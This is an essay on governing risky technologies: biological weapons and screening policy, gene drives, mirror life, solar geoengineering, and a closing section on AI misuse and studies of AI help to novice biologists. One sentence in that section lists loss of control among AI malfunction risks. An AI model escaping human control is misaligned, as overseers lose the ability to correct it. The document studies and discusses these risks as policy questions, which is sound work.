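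The Soviet Union helped create the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian drug maker. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible, and the American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues later showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

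Anthrax hardly ever passes between people, so the deaths did not spread further. The Soviet programme also worked on smallpox and plague, which do pass between people. Western governments learned the programme's true scale largely from defectors, the first of whom reached Britain in 1989. The treaty did not stop the programme, though secrecy and the need for tacit knowledge may have limited what it achieved.

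Nearly 190 states belong to the Biological Weapons Convention. The US State Department believes that Russia and North Korea still have offensive programmes, which Russia denies. In 2022 the members set up a working group to reconsider verification and compliance. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the United Nations that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. It is unclear how such a system could distinguish a vaccine plant from a weapons plant.

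### Rules for pathogen research

The United States stopped funding some gain-of-function work in 2014 while it assessed the risks, then resumed funding in 2017 with extra review. In May 2025 Trump ordered stricter rules, due within months. Reason magazine (2025) reported that by September the deadlines had passed with no new policy.

The U.S. government finally set out the rules in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. The policy bars federal funding for research that could seriously harm society by, for example, making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or reviving an extinct one. An independent body must review borderline projects. Scientists who fail to recognize and report prohibited work may lose federal funding for up to five years. According to a National Institutes of Health notice, *USG Policy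 for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects paused in 2025 must wait until the agency issues detailed requirements.

Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules applied to a short list of pathogens, whereas the new test is based on the research's likely consequences. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson welcomes case-by-case review of the grey areas because no list could anticipate every danger. The American Society for Microbiology fears that the restrictions will weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. The new test also requires scientists to predict results that their experiments may be meant to discover, so cautious universities could abandon useful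 projects.

The policy controls only federal money. Institutions that receive none are "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight. According to a footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would require a new law.

A separate proposal might improve the accident statistics. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a draft policy that would extend the agency's biosafety rules from genetic engineering to all biohazards. The policy would require institutions to report incidents including suspected laboratory infections and releases that could endanger the community. The public could comment until 19 October 2026.

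### Checking orders for DNA

Many biologists buy DNA from companies that make it to order. *Synthesis screening* means comparing each order with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. The US government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010 and later made screening a condition of research funding. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies (2026)* describes how Trump's 2025 executive order left the future of that requirement uncertain.

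The White House issued a replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organization in Washington, describes the terms. From October 2027, when the policy takes full effect, scientists with federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Government testers will try to defeat the suppliers' screening. The rules also require benchtop machines that print DNA inside a laboratory to block any job that an approved screener has not authorized.

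Privately funded buyers can still use a DNA supplier that does no screening, and such a supplier can undercut its more careful competitors. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would require suppliers to screen, and the House of Representatives has a similar bill. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in calling for such a law, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). They are partly concerned that AI could help novices in the laboratory.

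A buyer can also order from abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) compares efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign companies may adopt American standards to keep access to American customers. Suppliers content to sell elsewhere would not have this incentive.

### Heritable gene editing

Treaties and screening are meant to stop people whom nearly everyone opposes. Biologists also have to decide whether to use inventions that well-meaning people want and whose effects could outlast everyone involved in the decision. For example, a child whose genes were changed as an embryo can pass those changes on to their own children.

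In 2015 the organizers of an international summit said that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it. But in November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans and not made them public. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019.

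Researchers had deliberated but had no power to stop him, so the case resembles the unilateralist's curse. A 2020 survey led by the philosopher Françoise Baylis found that about 75 countries prohibited such pregnancies and none expressly allowed them. In 2025 three scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year moratorium, while an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study embryo editing.

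The twins may suffer harm that nobody can yet predict. But an edited human gene spreads only when its carriers have children. Harm to millions would therefore require many parents to choose editing, or many generations to pass, which would give governments decades to notice a problem.

### Gene drives

A *gene drive* removes much of that delay. An animal normally passes each of its two copies of a gene to half its offspring. A gene drive copies itself so that nearly all offspring inherit it, so it can spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it. Researchers hope to use gene drives to suppress the mosquitoes that transmit malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year.

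Suppose a drive always copies itself, does its carriers no harm and enters a population that mates at random. If it starts as a share p of all copies of the gene, its share after n generations is

1 − (1 − p)^(2^n)

A gene drive that starts at 1 per cent reaches 15 per cent after four generations and 92 per cent after eight. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at about 1 per cent. Real drives would spread less smoothly, because some carriers die early and wild populations evolve resistance. Scientists have also designed drives that should fade out after a limited time.

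Mosquitoes cross borders, so a country that approves a release could expose its neighbours to an organism they never accepted. Nobody has yet released a gene drive in the wild, so governments still have time to decide whether to allow it. In August 2025 Burkina Faso halted the work of Target Malaria, a research group that had just released genetically modified mosquitoes carrying no gene drive as an early step in its research.

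Two months later the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and conservation groups, voted on a moratorium. A draft in IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025) included gene drives among the releases that members should not consider for now. IUCN's *8th Sitting vote results* (2025) lists the motion as "Not approved". It failed by one vote, according to GMWatch (2025), a group that campaigns against genetic engineering.

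Members instead adopted a policy of judging each use of synthetic biology on its merits. *Innovation wins*, by Revive & Restore, which promotes genetic tools for conservation, reports 88 per cent support for the policy. The Wildlife Conservation Society (WCS) said the policy followed nearly eight years of consultation. WCS also claimed that the moratorium would have covered all synthetic biology in nature, including gene-edited crops, but the draft covered only modified wild organisms that can reproduce and spread, and the release of genetic material to silence genes.

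The IUCN's votes do not bind governments, but they took place before any release and involved many of the people who would have to live with one. The near tie on the moratorium suggests that members agreed much more on the need for careful assessment than on whether releases should wait for it.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and DNA uses right-handed ones. A mirror organism would reverse both. Nobody has made one, though several scientists had considered doing so an attractive long-term goal.

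In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe. Immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria often recognize microbes by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might escape many natural controls and infect people, animals and plants. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that the warning came with a 299-page technical report, and that the scientists thought the ability to build such an organism was at least a decade away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) suggests 10 to 30 years.

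Kate Adamala, the lead author, had been one of four scientists in charge of a large American grant for research on mirror cells. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, an opinion article, credits the warning with halting progress towards a mirror organism. It gives five reasons why the pause has held:

- Scientists in the field agreed that nobody could contain the harm.
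- No commercial money had gone into the dangerous work.
- The community was small enough to coordinate.
- No state was racing to succeed.
- The pioneers were willing to give up their own research.

The pause has yet to face a hard test, because nobody could have built the organism in the meantime anyway.

Scientists have since discussed the problem in Paris and Manchester. The American policy of July 2026 lists the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous research that cannot receive federal money. No treaty forbids making them, and a private or foreign laboratory could still try. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that nearly everyone agrees making mirror life would be a mistake, but finds that preventing it is proving difficult.

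It is difficult to decide which research to restrict, because work on mirror molecules has both benefits and risks. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but tools for producing them could also make it easier to build a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist whose group builds mirror molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that building a complete mirror organism is far beyond current abilities and that fear of it should not hold back useful work. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, reports that some scientists want a ban and others would accept heavy restrictions.

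The biology is also uncertain. Mint's claim that nothing in nature could stop mirror bacteria goes beyond the evidence, which comes from mirror molecules and ordinary microbes. A mirror bacterium could be harmless, because it would find fewer nutrients it could use and might lack the matching molecules that many germs need to invade a host. But testing this directly would require making one, and researchers could not count on bringing it back under control if it proved harmful.

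Critics have a stronger case against limiting mirror molecules than against banning the creation of a whole mirror organism, because limits on the molecules would delay medicines to prevent something that may be decades away. A ban on building the organism has very little downside now, since no company sells one and no patient depends on one. Mirror life also largely avoids the Collingridge dilemma, because scientists have identified the possible harm before any business depends on the technology.

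## Solar geoengineering and who decides on it

*Solar geoengineering* is the intentional cooling of the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Governments may find it harder to give up than mirror life, because some would have strong reasons to try it in a hotter world. Nobody has yet used it on a scale that would change the climate, so there is still time to deliberate. But one country might be able to change the temperature for all the others.

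### How it would cool the planet

The leading method is *stratospheric aerosol injection*, which means putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, where it would react with water vapour to form tiny droplets of sulphuric acid. The droplets would spread around the globe and reflect about 1 per cent of incoming sunlight. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the Earth's surface by about 0.5 °C for a year or two after it erupted in 1991 (Weitzman, 2015, *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*).

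Rain washes sulphur out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. In the stratosphere, sulphur particles typically last 12 to 18 months, according to *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?* (Roberts, 2026), an interview with the head of the research group Reflective. Aircraft would therefore have to keep replacing them. Scientists still disagree by a factor of two about some of the particles' basic physics.

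The particles would cool the planet without removing any carbon dioxide, so the oceans would keep absorbing the gas and becoming more acidic. Weitzman cites estimates that about 70 per cent of the peak increase in carbon dioxide would remain a century after all emissions stopped, and about 40 per cent after a thousand years. A programme that offset a lot of warming might have to run for centuries, unless people also found a way to remove the gas from the air.

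Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight would not restore the old climate. A cooler surface evaporates less water, and reflecting sunlight reduces global rainfall more than an equal amount of greenhouse warming increases it. A programme that fully restored an earlier temperature would therefore leave the world somewhat drier on average. Sulphate particles also damage the ozone layer. The effects would help some places and harm others. *This technology could alter the entire planet* describes a projection in which 100 million more people in West Africa would be at risk of malaria. A health researcher who worked on the projection calls this "redistributing the risk".

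The benefits depend heavily on the dose. BGR's *Study Shows That Launching Anti-Solar Spray Into Space Might Solve Heat Waves* reports simulations of marine heatwaves by a team at Michigan State University and other institutions. In the simulations, injecting up to 11 million tons of sulphur dioxide a year made the heatwaves 25 per cent less intense, and up to 22 million tons made them 75 per cent less intense. The larger dose is about what Pinatubo released, but the aircraft would have to deliver it every year.

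### What it would cost

Smith and Wagner (2018), in *Stratospheric aerosol injection tactics and costs in the first 15 years*, asked aircraft and engine makers what a modest programme, starting in a hypothetical 2033, would need to halve the rate of global warming. They found that no existing aircraft could carry a heavy load to 20 kilometres and stay there, so they designed one with very large wings and four engines. It would carry 25 tonnes of molten sulphur and burn it on board to make twice its weight in sulphur dioxide.

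| | Year 1 | Year 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 8 | 95 |
| Flights | About 4,000 | About 60,000 |
| Sulphur dioxide released | 0.2 million tonnes | 3 million tonnes |
| Cooling | 0.02 °C | 0.3 °C |
| Cost for the year | $0.3 billion | $4.1 billion |

Smith and Wagner estimate that the programme would cost about $3.5 billion before the first flight and an average of $2.25 billion a year after that. When they wrote, about 50 countries had military budgets above $3 billion. Their estimate excludes monitoring the effects, which they suggest might add $3 billion a year.

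These low costs are for only 0.3 °C of cooling after 15 years. Geo News' *Scientists warn of new risks linked to plan to dim the Sun* (2026) gives an estimate that cooling of 0.6 to 1 °C would take about 12 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide. At Smith and Wagner's price of about $1,400 a tonne, delivering that much would cost around $17 billion a year. Fewer countries could afford this, but it would still cost far less than replacing the world's fossil fuels.

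A country with enough money would still need places to fly from. Smith and Wagner chose bases at 15 and 30 degrees north and south of the equator, and no country spans that range. Flying to all four latitudes from a single equatorial base would roughly double the number of aircraft and the cost. No country could hide thousands of flights by airliner-sized aircraft, so other governments would have time to object, impose sanctions or threaten force. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's conclusion that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. A large country with willing partners could more realistically do so than a billionaire or a small state.

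### The free driver

Economists usually describe climate change as a *free-rider* problem. Cutting emissions is expensive and everyone shares the benefit, so each country is tempted to leave the work to others. Weitzman argued that geoengineering creates the opposite problem, because it is so cheap that the country that wants the most cooling can supply it alone, and everyone else has to live with the result. He called this country the *free driver*.

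Suppose five countries with equal populations want 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5 °C of cooling, and none of them can undo what another does. If the first four settle on a smaller amount, the fifth simply adds more until the total reaches 1.5 °C. One way to measure the dissatisfaction is to square the distance between each country's wish and the outcome, then add up the results:

1.5² + 1.2² + 1.0² + 0.7² + 0² = 5.18

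With 0.62 °C of cooling, the average of what the countries want, the total is only 1.31. With no cooling it is 3.23, so these countries would be better off as a group if nobody had the technology than if the fifth could use it freely. The example differs from the unilateralist's curse because the countries want different amounts of cooling and none of them has misjudged anything.

Weitzman measured the losses differently, because he thought too much geoengineering was probably more dangerous than too little. If the actual level is y and a country wants x, its loss is

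λ × (y − x) if y is above x, or (1 − λ) × (x − y) if y is below x

He suggested setting λ at 3/4, which makes each unit of excess three times as bad as a unit of shortfall. He then proved that the total loss is smallest under a voting rule that requires a share λ of the votes, here three-quarters, to raise the level of geoengineering and only the remaining quarter to lower it.

In the example, four of the five countries would vote to go from zero to 0.3 °C, which is enough. Only three would vote to continue to 0.5 °C, which is too few. One country would vote to return to zero, but that requires a quarter of the votes and one country is only a fifth.

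| Who decides | Cooling | Total squared distance | Total loss with Weitzman's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may cool | 0 °C | 3.23 | 0.78 |
| Three-quarters vote | 0.3 °C | 1.82 | 0.70 |
| Average of all wishes | 0.62 °C | 1.31 | 1.06 |
| The free driver | 1.5 °C | 5.18 | 3.30 |

The free driver produces the worst outcome on either measure. With Weitzman's weights, a complete ban is almost as good as the vote, but on squared distances it is much worse than the average wish. The case for a ban therefore depends partly on how much worse it is to cool the planet too much than too little, which nobody has measured.

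Weitzman conceded that his proposal was almost surely naive. Governments have rarely accepted binding international votes, and his proof assumes that every country weighs too much cooling against too little in the same way. A country that lost the vote could still send up its aircraft unless others were prepared to punish it. In economic simulations, India and developing Asia tend to become the free drivers because they have the most to lose from heat. Richer countries that caused more of the warming would find it hard to justify punishing them.

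### A laboratory test

Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested Weitzman's prediction on 144 students at the University of Bologna. The students worked in pairs, and each pair played the part of a country. The instructions never mentioned the climate, only "production". Each pair had an ideal amount of total production for its group, either 2, 6 or 10 units, and earned

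150 − 4 × (units it produced) − 10 × (distance between the group's total and its ideal)

A pair whose ideal was 10 gained by producing more whenever the total was below 10, because each unit cost it 4 and saved it 10. After ten practice-like rounds in groups of two pairs, the students played 15 rounds in groups of six pairs, with two pairs for each ideal. These larger groups would have earned the most in total by producing 6 units. They produced 9.8 on average, almost exactly what the free-driver theory predicts, and earned 82 per cent of the possible maximum.

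In half of the sessions, pairs could also pay to cancel other pairs' production. Theory predicted that pairs would spend heavily to counteract each other, with total production ending at 6 units and the groups earning 67 per cent of the maximum. The total averaged 5.97 units, but it was exactly 6 in only 4.4 per cent of rounds. It was zero or lower in about 23 per cent of rounds and 15 or higher in about 16 per cent. The groups earned 34 per cent of the maximum.

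The large swings in the total did more damage than the wasted effort. Each pair had to guess what five others would do, and a wrong guess moved the total a long way. Even the pairs that wanted the least production, and so seemed to have the most to gain from being able to cancel it, earned an average of only 33 per round, compared with 70 when nobody could cancel it.

Abatayo and colleagues did not let the pairs negotiate with one another, impose sanctions or sign a treaty, and a mistake in one round had no effect on the next. Governments can talk, so they might avoid much of this chaos. The experiment is better evidence that people respond to the free driver's incentives than of how states would behave. Still, it gives little reason to hope that being able to undo cooling would solve the problem.

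### Counter-geoengineering and hostile use

Parker, Horton and Keith (2018) call this power *counter-geoengineering* in *Stopping solar geoengineering through technical means*. A country could release something that warms the planet, such as a powerful greenhouse gas, or try to neutralize the reflective particles. The threat might deter others from cooling the planet without agreement. Parker and colleagues warn that it could also be politically destabilizing, since each side might increase its efforts in response to the other.

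Geoengineering would be a poor weapon, though a government might still try to use it against an enemy, for example by weakening the rains that the enemy's farmers depend on. Winds carry the particles around the world, so the attacker could not protect its own harvests or its allies', and the flights would reveal who was responsible. Smith and Wagner conclude that stratospheric injection is "not a precision weapon". A treaty in force since 1978 also forbids its members from modifying the environment for hostile purposes when the effects would be widespread, long-lasting or severe.

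A mistaken accusation seems more likely to start a conflict. If the monsoon failed the year after one country began cooling the planet, its neighbours might blame the programme for a drought that would have happened anyway. Scientists could compare the weather with their models, but they could seldom prove what caused a single bad season.

Rivalry could also hurry governments into a programme. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (March'2026)* (2026) describes a report by the American Council for Capital Formation, led by a former climate adviser to Trump, which treats the technology as a national security matter. The report urges the United States to lead in research and regulation, and warns of strategic risks if China advances first. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, finds that states and companies increasingly seem to seek a strategic advantage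 from geoengineering while the rules lag behind. Such a race would create pressure similar to that behind Bostrom's Type-2a, even though the technology makes a poor weapon.

### Termination shock

If a large programme stopped suddenly, the warming it had been masking would return quickly, an effect called *termination shock*. If the particles last one year on average, the share left in the stratosphere t years after the last flight is about e^(−t), or 61 per cent after six months, 37 per cent after a year and 14 per cent after two. The oceans would slow the warming a little. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* explains that the shock would follow if a large programme ended abruptly and did not restart within a year or two.

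The damage would depend on how much warming the particles had offset. The planet now warms by roughly a quarter of a degree per decade, so the return of the 0.3 °C offset in Smith and Wagner's programme would be harmful but not unprecedented. If a programme had offset 3 °C, much of that warming could return within a decade or two. Farmers, forests and coral reefs would have far less time to adapt than if the planet had warmed gradually.

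Seth Baum and colleagues described the worst version in 2013 as a "double catastrophe". A war or pandemic causes society to collapse, and nobody can keep the aircraft flying. Rapid warming then hits survivors who are already short of food and medicine. Baum and colleagues thought the outcome was hard to predict but could plausibly include human extinction. They concluded that the decision to use geoengineering should depend on whether a double catastrophe was more likely than a catastrophe from unchecked climate change.

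Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, examined four ways in which stratospheric injection could contribute to a global catastrophe. It might have severe, unforeseen ecological effects, though they thought this very unlikely. It could worsen another disaster, such as a nuclear war, or strain farming and other interdependent systems. Their greatest concern was *latent risk*, a danger that stays dormant until something triggers it, as ending the flights would trigger termination shock. They thought a small, well-coordinated programme would add very little risk, but judged heavy reliance on injection imprudent for now. They could not say whether injection would be worse than the warming.

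Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, responded to earlier versions of this worry by arguing that researchers had studied how bad the shock would be but had hardly considered how likely it was. McSweeney (2018), in *Solar geoengineering*, reports Parker and Irvine's view that people had "significantly overestimated" the risk. Stopping would harm almost everyone, so governments would have a strong motive to start again. If several countries could each maintain the cooling, neither terrorists nor a single country, even after a change of government, could end it.

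Suppose three countries each keep a fleet that can do the whole job, and each has a one in 20 chance of losing its fleet within a decade. If the losses are independent and nobody rebuilds, the chance of losing all three is one in 8,000. But a nuclear war between the three countries could destroy every fleet at once.

Parker and Irvine claim only that a system with backup equipment, run by agreement among a few powerful countries, should withstand "all but the most extreme catastrophes". Their argument does not rule out the double catastrophe, which begins with such an event, but it makes termination after a strike, an election or a terrorist attack look much less likely. The backups would have to last as long as the programme, perhaps for centuries, and a government that had not needed its spare aircraft for 50 years might be tempted to stop paying for them.

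### Deaths from going without

Refusing to use solar geoengineering could also lead to more deaths. In 2024 Anthony Harding and colleagues combined climate models with records of how death rates vary with temperature. They estimated that using solar geoengineering to cool a much warmer world by 1 °C would prevent about 400,000 temperature-related deaths a year late this century. Most of the people saved would live in hot, poor countries, while some colder and richer places would have more deaths from cold. The number of deaths prevented was roughly ten times the number they expected from the particles' effects on air quality and the ozone layer.

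This is a strong reason not to treat refusal as the safe option. Governments would face Baum's great downside dilemma. But Harding and colleagues counted only some of the effects, and they assumed an idealized programme with no free driver, war over rainfall or sudden stop. Meier and Traeger (2026) also believe that geoengineering could save lives, but warn that economic models showing large benefits are highly sensitive to assumptions about the damage it would do.

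If a programme saved 400,000 lives a year for 50 years, it would save 20 million. A 1 per cent chance of a termination shock that killed 2 billion people would cancel that benefit, because the expected deaths would also be 20 million. A 0.1 per cent chance would cancel a tenth of it. Nobody can estimate the chance of such a shock, or its death toll, well enough to choose between these figures, so researchers who disagree about termination shock will tend to disagree about the whole programme, even if they accept the same estimate of deaths from heat.

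### Experiments, companies and bans

Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) reports that research had so far consisted of modelling and a handful of small outdoor experiments. Such experiments usually release too few particles to affect the climate. The climate scientist Katharine Ricke told Undark that people have a well-founded anxiety about what each experiment will lead to. Many researchers also avoided the subject for years. Another climate scientist, Jessica Wan, says in O'Callaghan's *'It's extremely controversial'* (2026) that it was "pretty taboo" because people saw it as a way to deter cuts in emissions.

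Opponents have stopped several experiments. In 2021 a Harvard team planned to test its equipment on a balloon above northern Sweden, without releasing any particles. The Swedish Space Corporation cancelled the flight after objections from environmental groups and from the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people. Harvard ended the project in March 2024. Three months later the city council of Alameda, California, stopped a University of Washington team from spraying sea salt from a retired aircraft carrier for research into brightening clouds.

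Public money has since grown. In 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate, including a few small outdoor experiments. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* sets out what it would take to reduce the main technical doubts about sulphur injection:

| Stage | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Review of existing evidence | 2–3 years | $30–75 million |
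| Small outdoor tests of how the particles form and grow | 4–8 years | $70–150 million |
| Tests of how the particles spread around the world | 4–11 years | $270 million–$1.14 billion |
| Cooling under close observation | Continuous | Not yet estimated |

The first three stages would take 10 to 22 years if they followed one another. Reflective expects them to remove much of the uncertainty about how strongly the particles cool, but some would remain until cooling had begun. The Collingridge dilemma is therefore unusually severe here. Some effects on regional rainfall would show up clearly only in a programme large enough to cause them, and by then ending the programme might bring back unwanted warming.

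In April 2022 Luke Iseman, an American entrepreneur, released a helium balloon containing sulphur dioxide in Baja California, Mexico. His company, Make Sunsets, planned to sell "cooling credits" at $10 for each gram of the gas, and the British magazine Prospect reports that it raised $750,000 in venture capital. Iseman broke no law, and he says in Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*, "We shouldn't have to ask permission to try to fix it." Mexico's government announced in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments, and the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from the company in April 2025.

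Make Sunsets poses no physical danger to the climate. It charges $10 a gram, about 7,000 times Smith and Wagner's cost estimate, and at that price the first year of their programme would cost $2 trillion. The company matters more as a precedent, because it acted without asking anyone while universities were cancelling much more careful work.

bGlobal's *Блокиране на слънцето*, a Bulgarian article, reports that Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American start-up, raised $60 million in October 2025 on top of an earlier $15 million. Stardust says its particle contains no sulphate and would avoid harm to the ozone layer, but at the time it had not revealed what the particle was. It hoped to begin outdoor experiments and publish peer-reviewed studies in 2026. Its chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, argues that governments might decide in ten years that they need the technology and find that nobody has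 done the research. That is a good reason to do research, but a company that profits from deployment is a poor judge of whether to deploy. Smith and Wagner, who favour studying the technology, think profit should play no part in the decision.

Several American states have banned the release of substances to alter the weather or sunlight, including Tennessee in 2024 and Florida and Louisiana in 2025. Florida's law allows prison sentences of up to five years. Some supporters of these laws believe in "chemtrails", a conspiracy theory that aircraft are already secretly spraying the public. The bans apply only to releases within each state, so they cannot keep out particles that another country releases.

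### The proposal for a non-use agreement

In January 2022 the political scientist Frank Biermann and colleagues proposed an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering. Stuff reports that 60 scientists joined the original call, and several hundred more have signed since. Governments that accepted the agreement would promise not to fund the technology's development, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents on it or deploy it. They would also oppose its adoption as a policy option in international bodies.

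Biermann and colleagues argued that nobody can fully know the risks of solar geoengineering before it is deployed, and that the prospect of cheap cooling would weaken efforts to cut emissions. They also argued that existing institutions could not control the technology fairly. Poor countries would have to live with decisions made by the powerful, and five states would have a veto in the United Nations Security Council. Many of the people affected would lack both the good information and the power to refuse that the test of deliberation set out earlier requires.

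Governments' record so far supports the last argument. In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to avoid geoengineering that could affect nature, apart from small studies. The decision is not binding, and the United States is not a member. In 2024 Switzerland asked the United Nations Environment Assembly to set up a group of experts on solar geoengineering, but withdrew the proposal when countries could not agree. Several African governments wanted an agreement not to use the technology instead.

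Critics reply that banning experiments would preserve the ignorance that makes the technology dangerous. A country facing unbearable heat in 2050 might use it anyway, with aircraft and particles that nobody had tested outdoors. Talati (2025), in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, calls for inclusive and accountable oversight of research. Such oversight could require public reporting, limits on the size of each test and consent from people nearby. It would do less to address the fear that research creates companies, careers and hopes that make deployment harder to refuse.

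A non-use agreement would also have to satisfy the country most tempted to break it. In the five-country example, a ban gives the fifth country none of the 1.5 °C it wants, and Weitzman's vote gives it only 0.3 °C. If its people were dying of heat, it would probably demand faster emissions cuts and money for cooling, hospitals and sea walls before it agreed to a ban.

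## Misuse and malfunction of advanced AI

Hundreds of millions of people already use advanced AI. Much of the worry now concerns *AI agents*, programs that pursue a task over many steps by running code, searching the web or sending messages. An agent's core is a language model, a network of billions of numbers. Engineers train the model to predict enormous amounts of text instead of writing its behaviour line by line. They then set it tasks, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An engineer could read the rules that made MCAS push the nose of a 737 MAX down, but nobody can yet read a model's numbers in that way, so developers learn what a model will do mainly by testing it.

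The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by international experts, sorts the risks into malicious use, such as crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons; malfunctions, such as unreliability and loss of control; and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critique of the previous edition, notes that that edition tied systemic risks to the widespread deployment of AI. This makes them the closest match to adoption without deliberation. The critique also objects that a reliable system is not necessarily safe, as Leveson argued about older technologies.

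### AI help for novices in the laboratory

Language models can answer hard questions about biology. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems. But laboratory work also requires tacit knowledge, and Ouagrham-Gormley found that even well-funded weapons programmes struggled to acquire it.

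Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested in a randomized trial whether AI could supply that skill (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other half had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the procedures.

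Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily explain the difference, but with so few successes, a trial of this size would probably not have detected even a true doubling of the success rate. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, and at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more of its members succeeded. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models of 2025 may therefore have helped a little, but they probably did not greatly expand what a beginner could do.

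Novices gained far more from AI when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models alone often did better than novices using them.

Tacit knowledge is one explanation for the gap between the two studies, and bad advice from the models is another. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the conversations from the laboratory trial and found that the models were often wrong. They also report that models gave more accurate advice by 2026. If wrong answers held the novices back, the trial is weak evidence of how much newer models help, which only another trial could measure.

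Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and argue that inexperience is a weak safeguard because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They write for SecureBio, which works to prevent biological attacks, and draw on their colleagues' laboratory experience. The trial gives some reason to doubt this, since only nine of the 153 participants finished the central tasks, and they had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would first have to obtain. But even if 94 in 100 beginners fail, the risk grows with the number who try.

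A large effect on skill might change the overall danger less than one would expect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. These estimates are opinions about an event with almost no track record.

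Developers have become more worried about their own models. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) describes an Anthropic test in which people had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored higher and made fewer serious errors than those who used only the internet. Anthropic then added protections, saying it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education. The test measured only written planning, and Anthropic describes the biological danger as unlikely but very serious.

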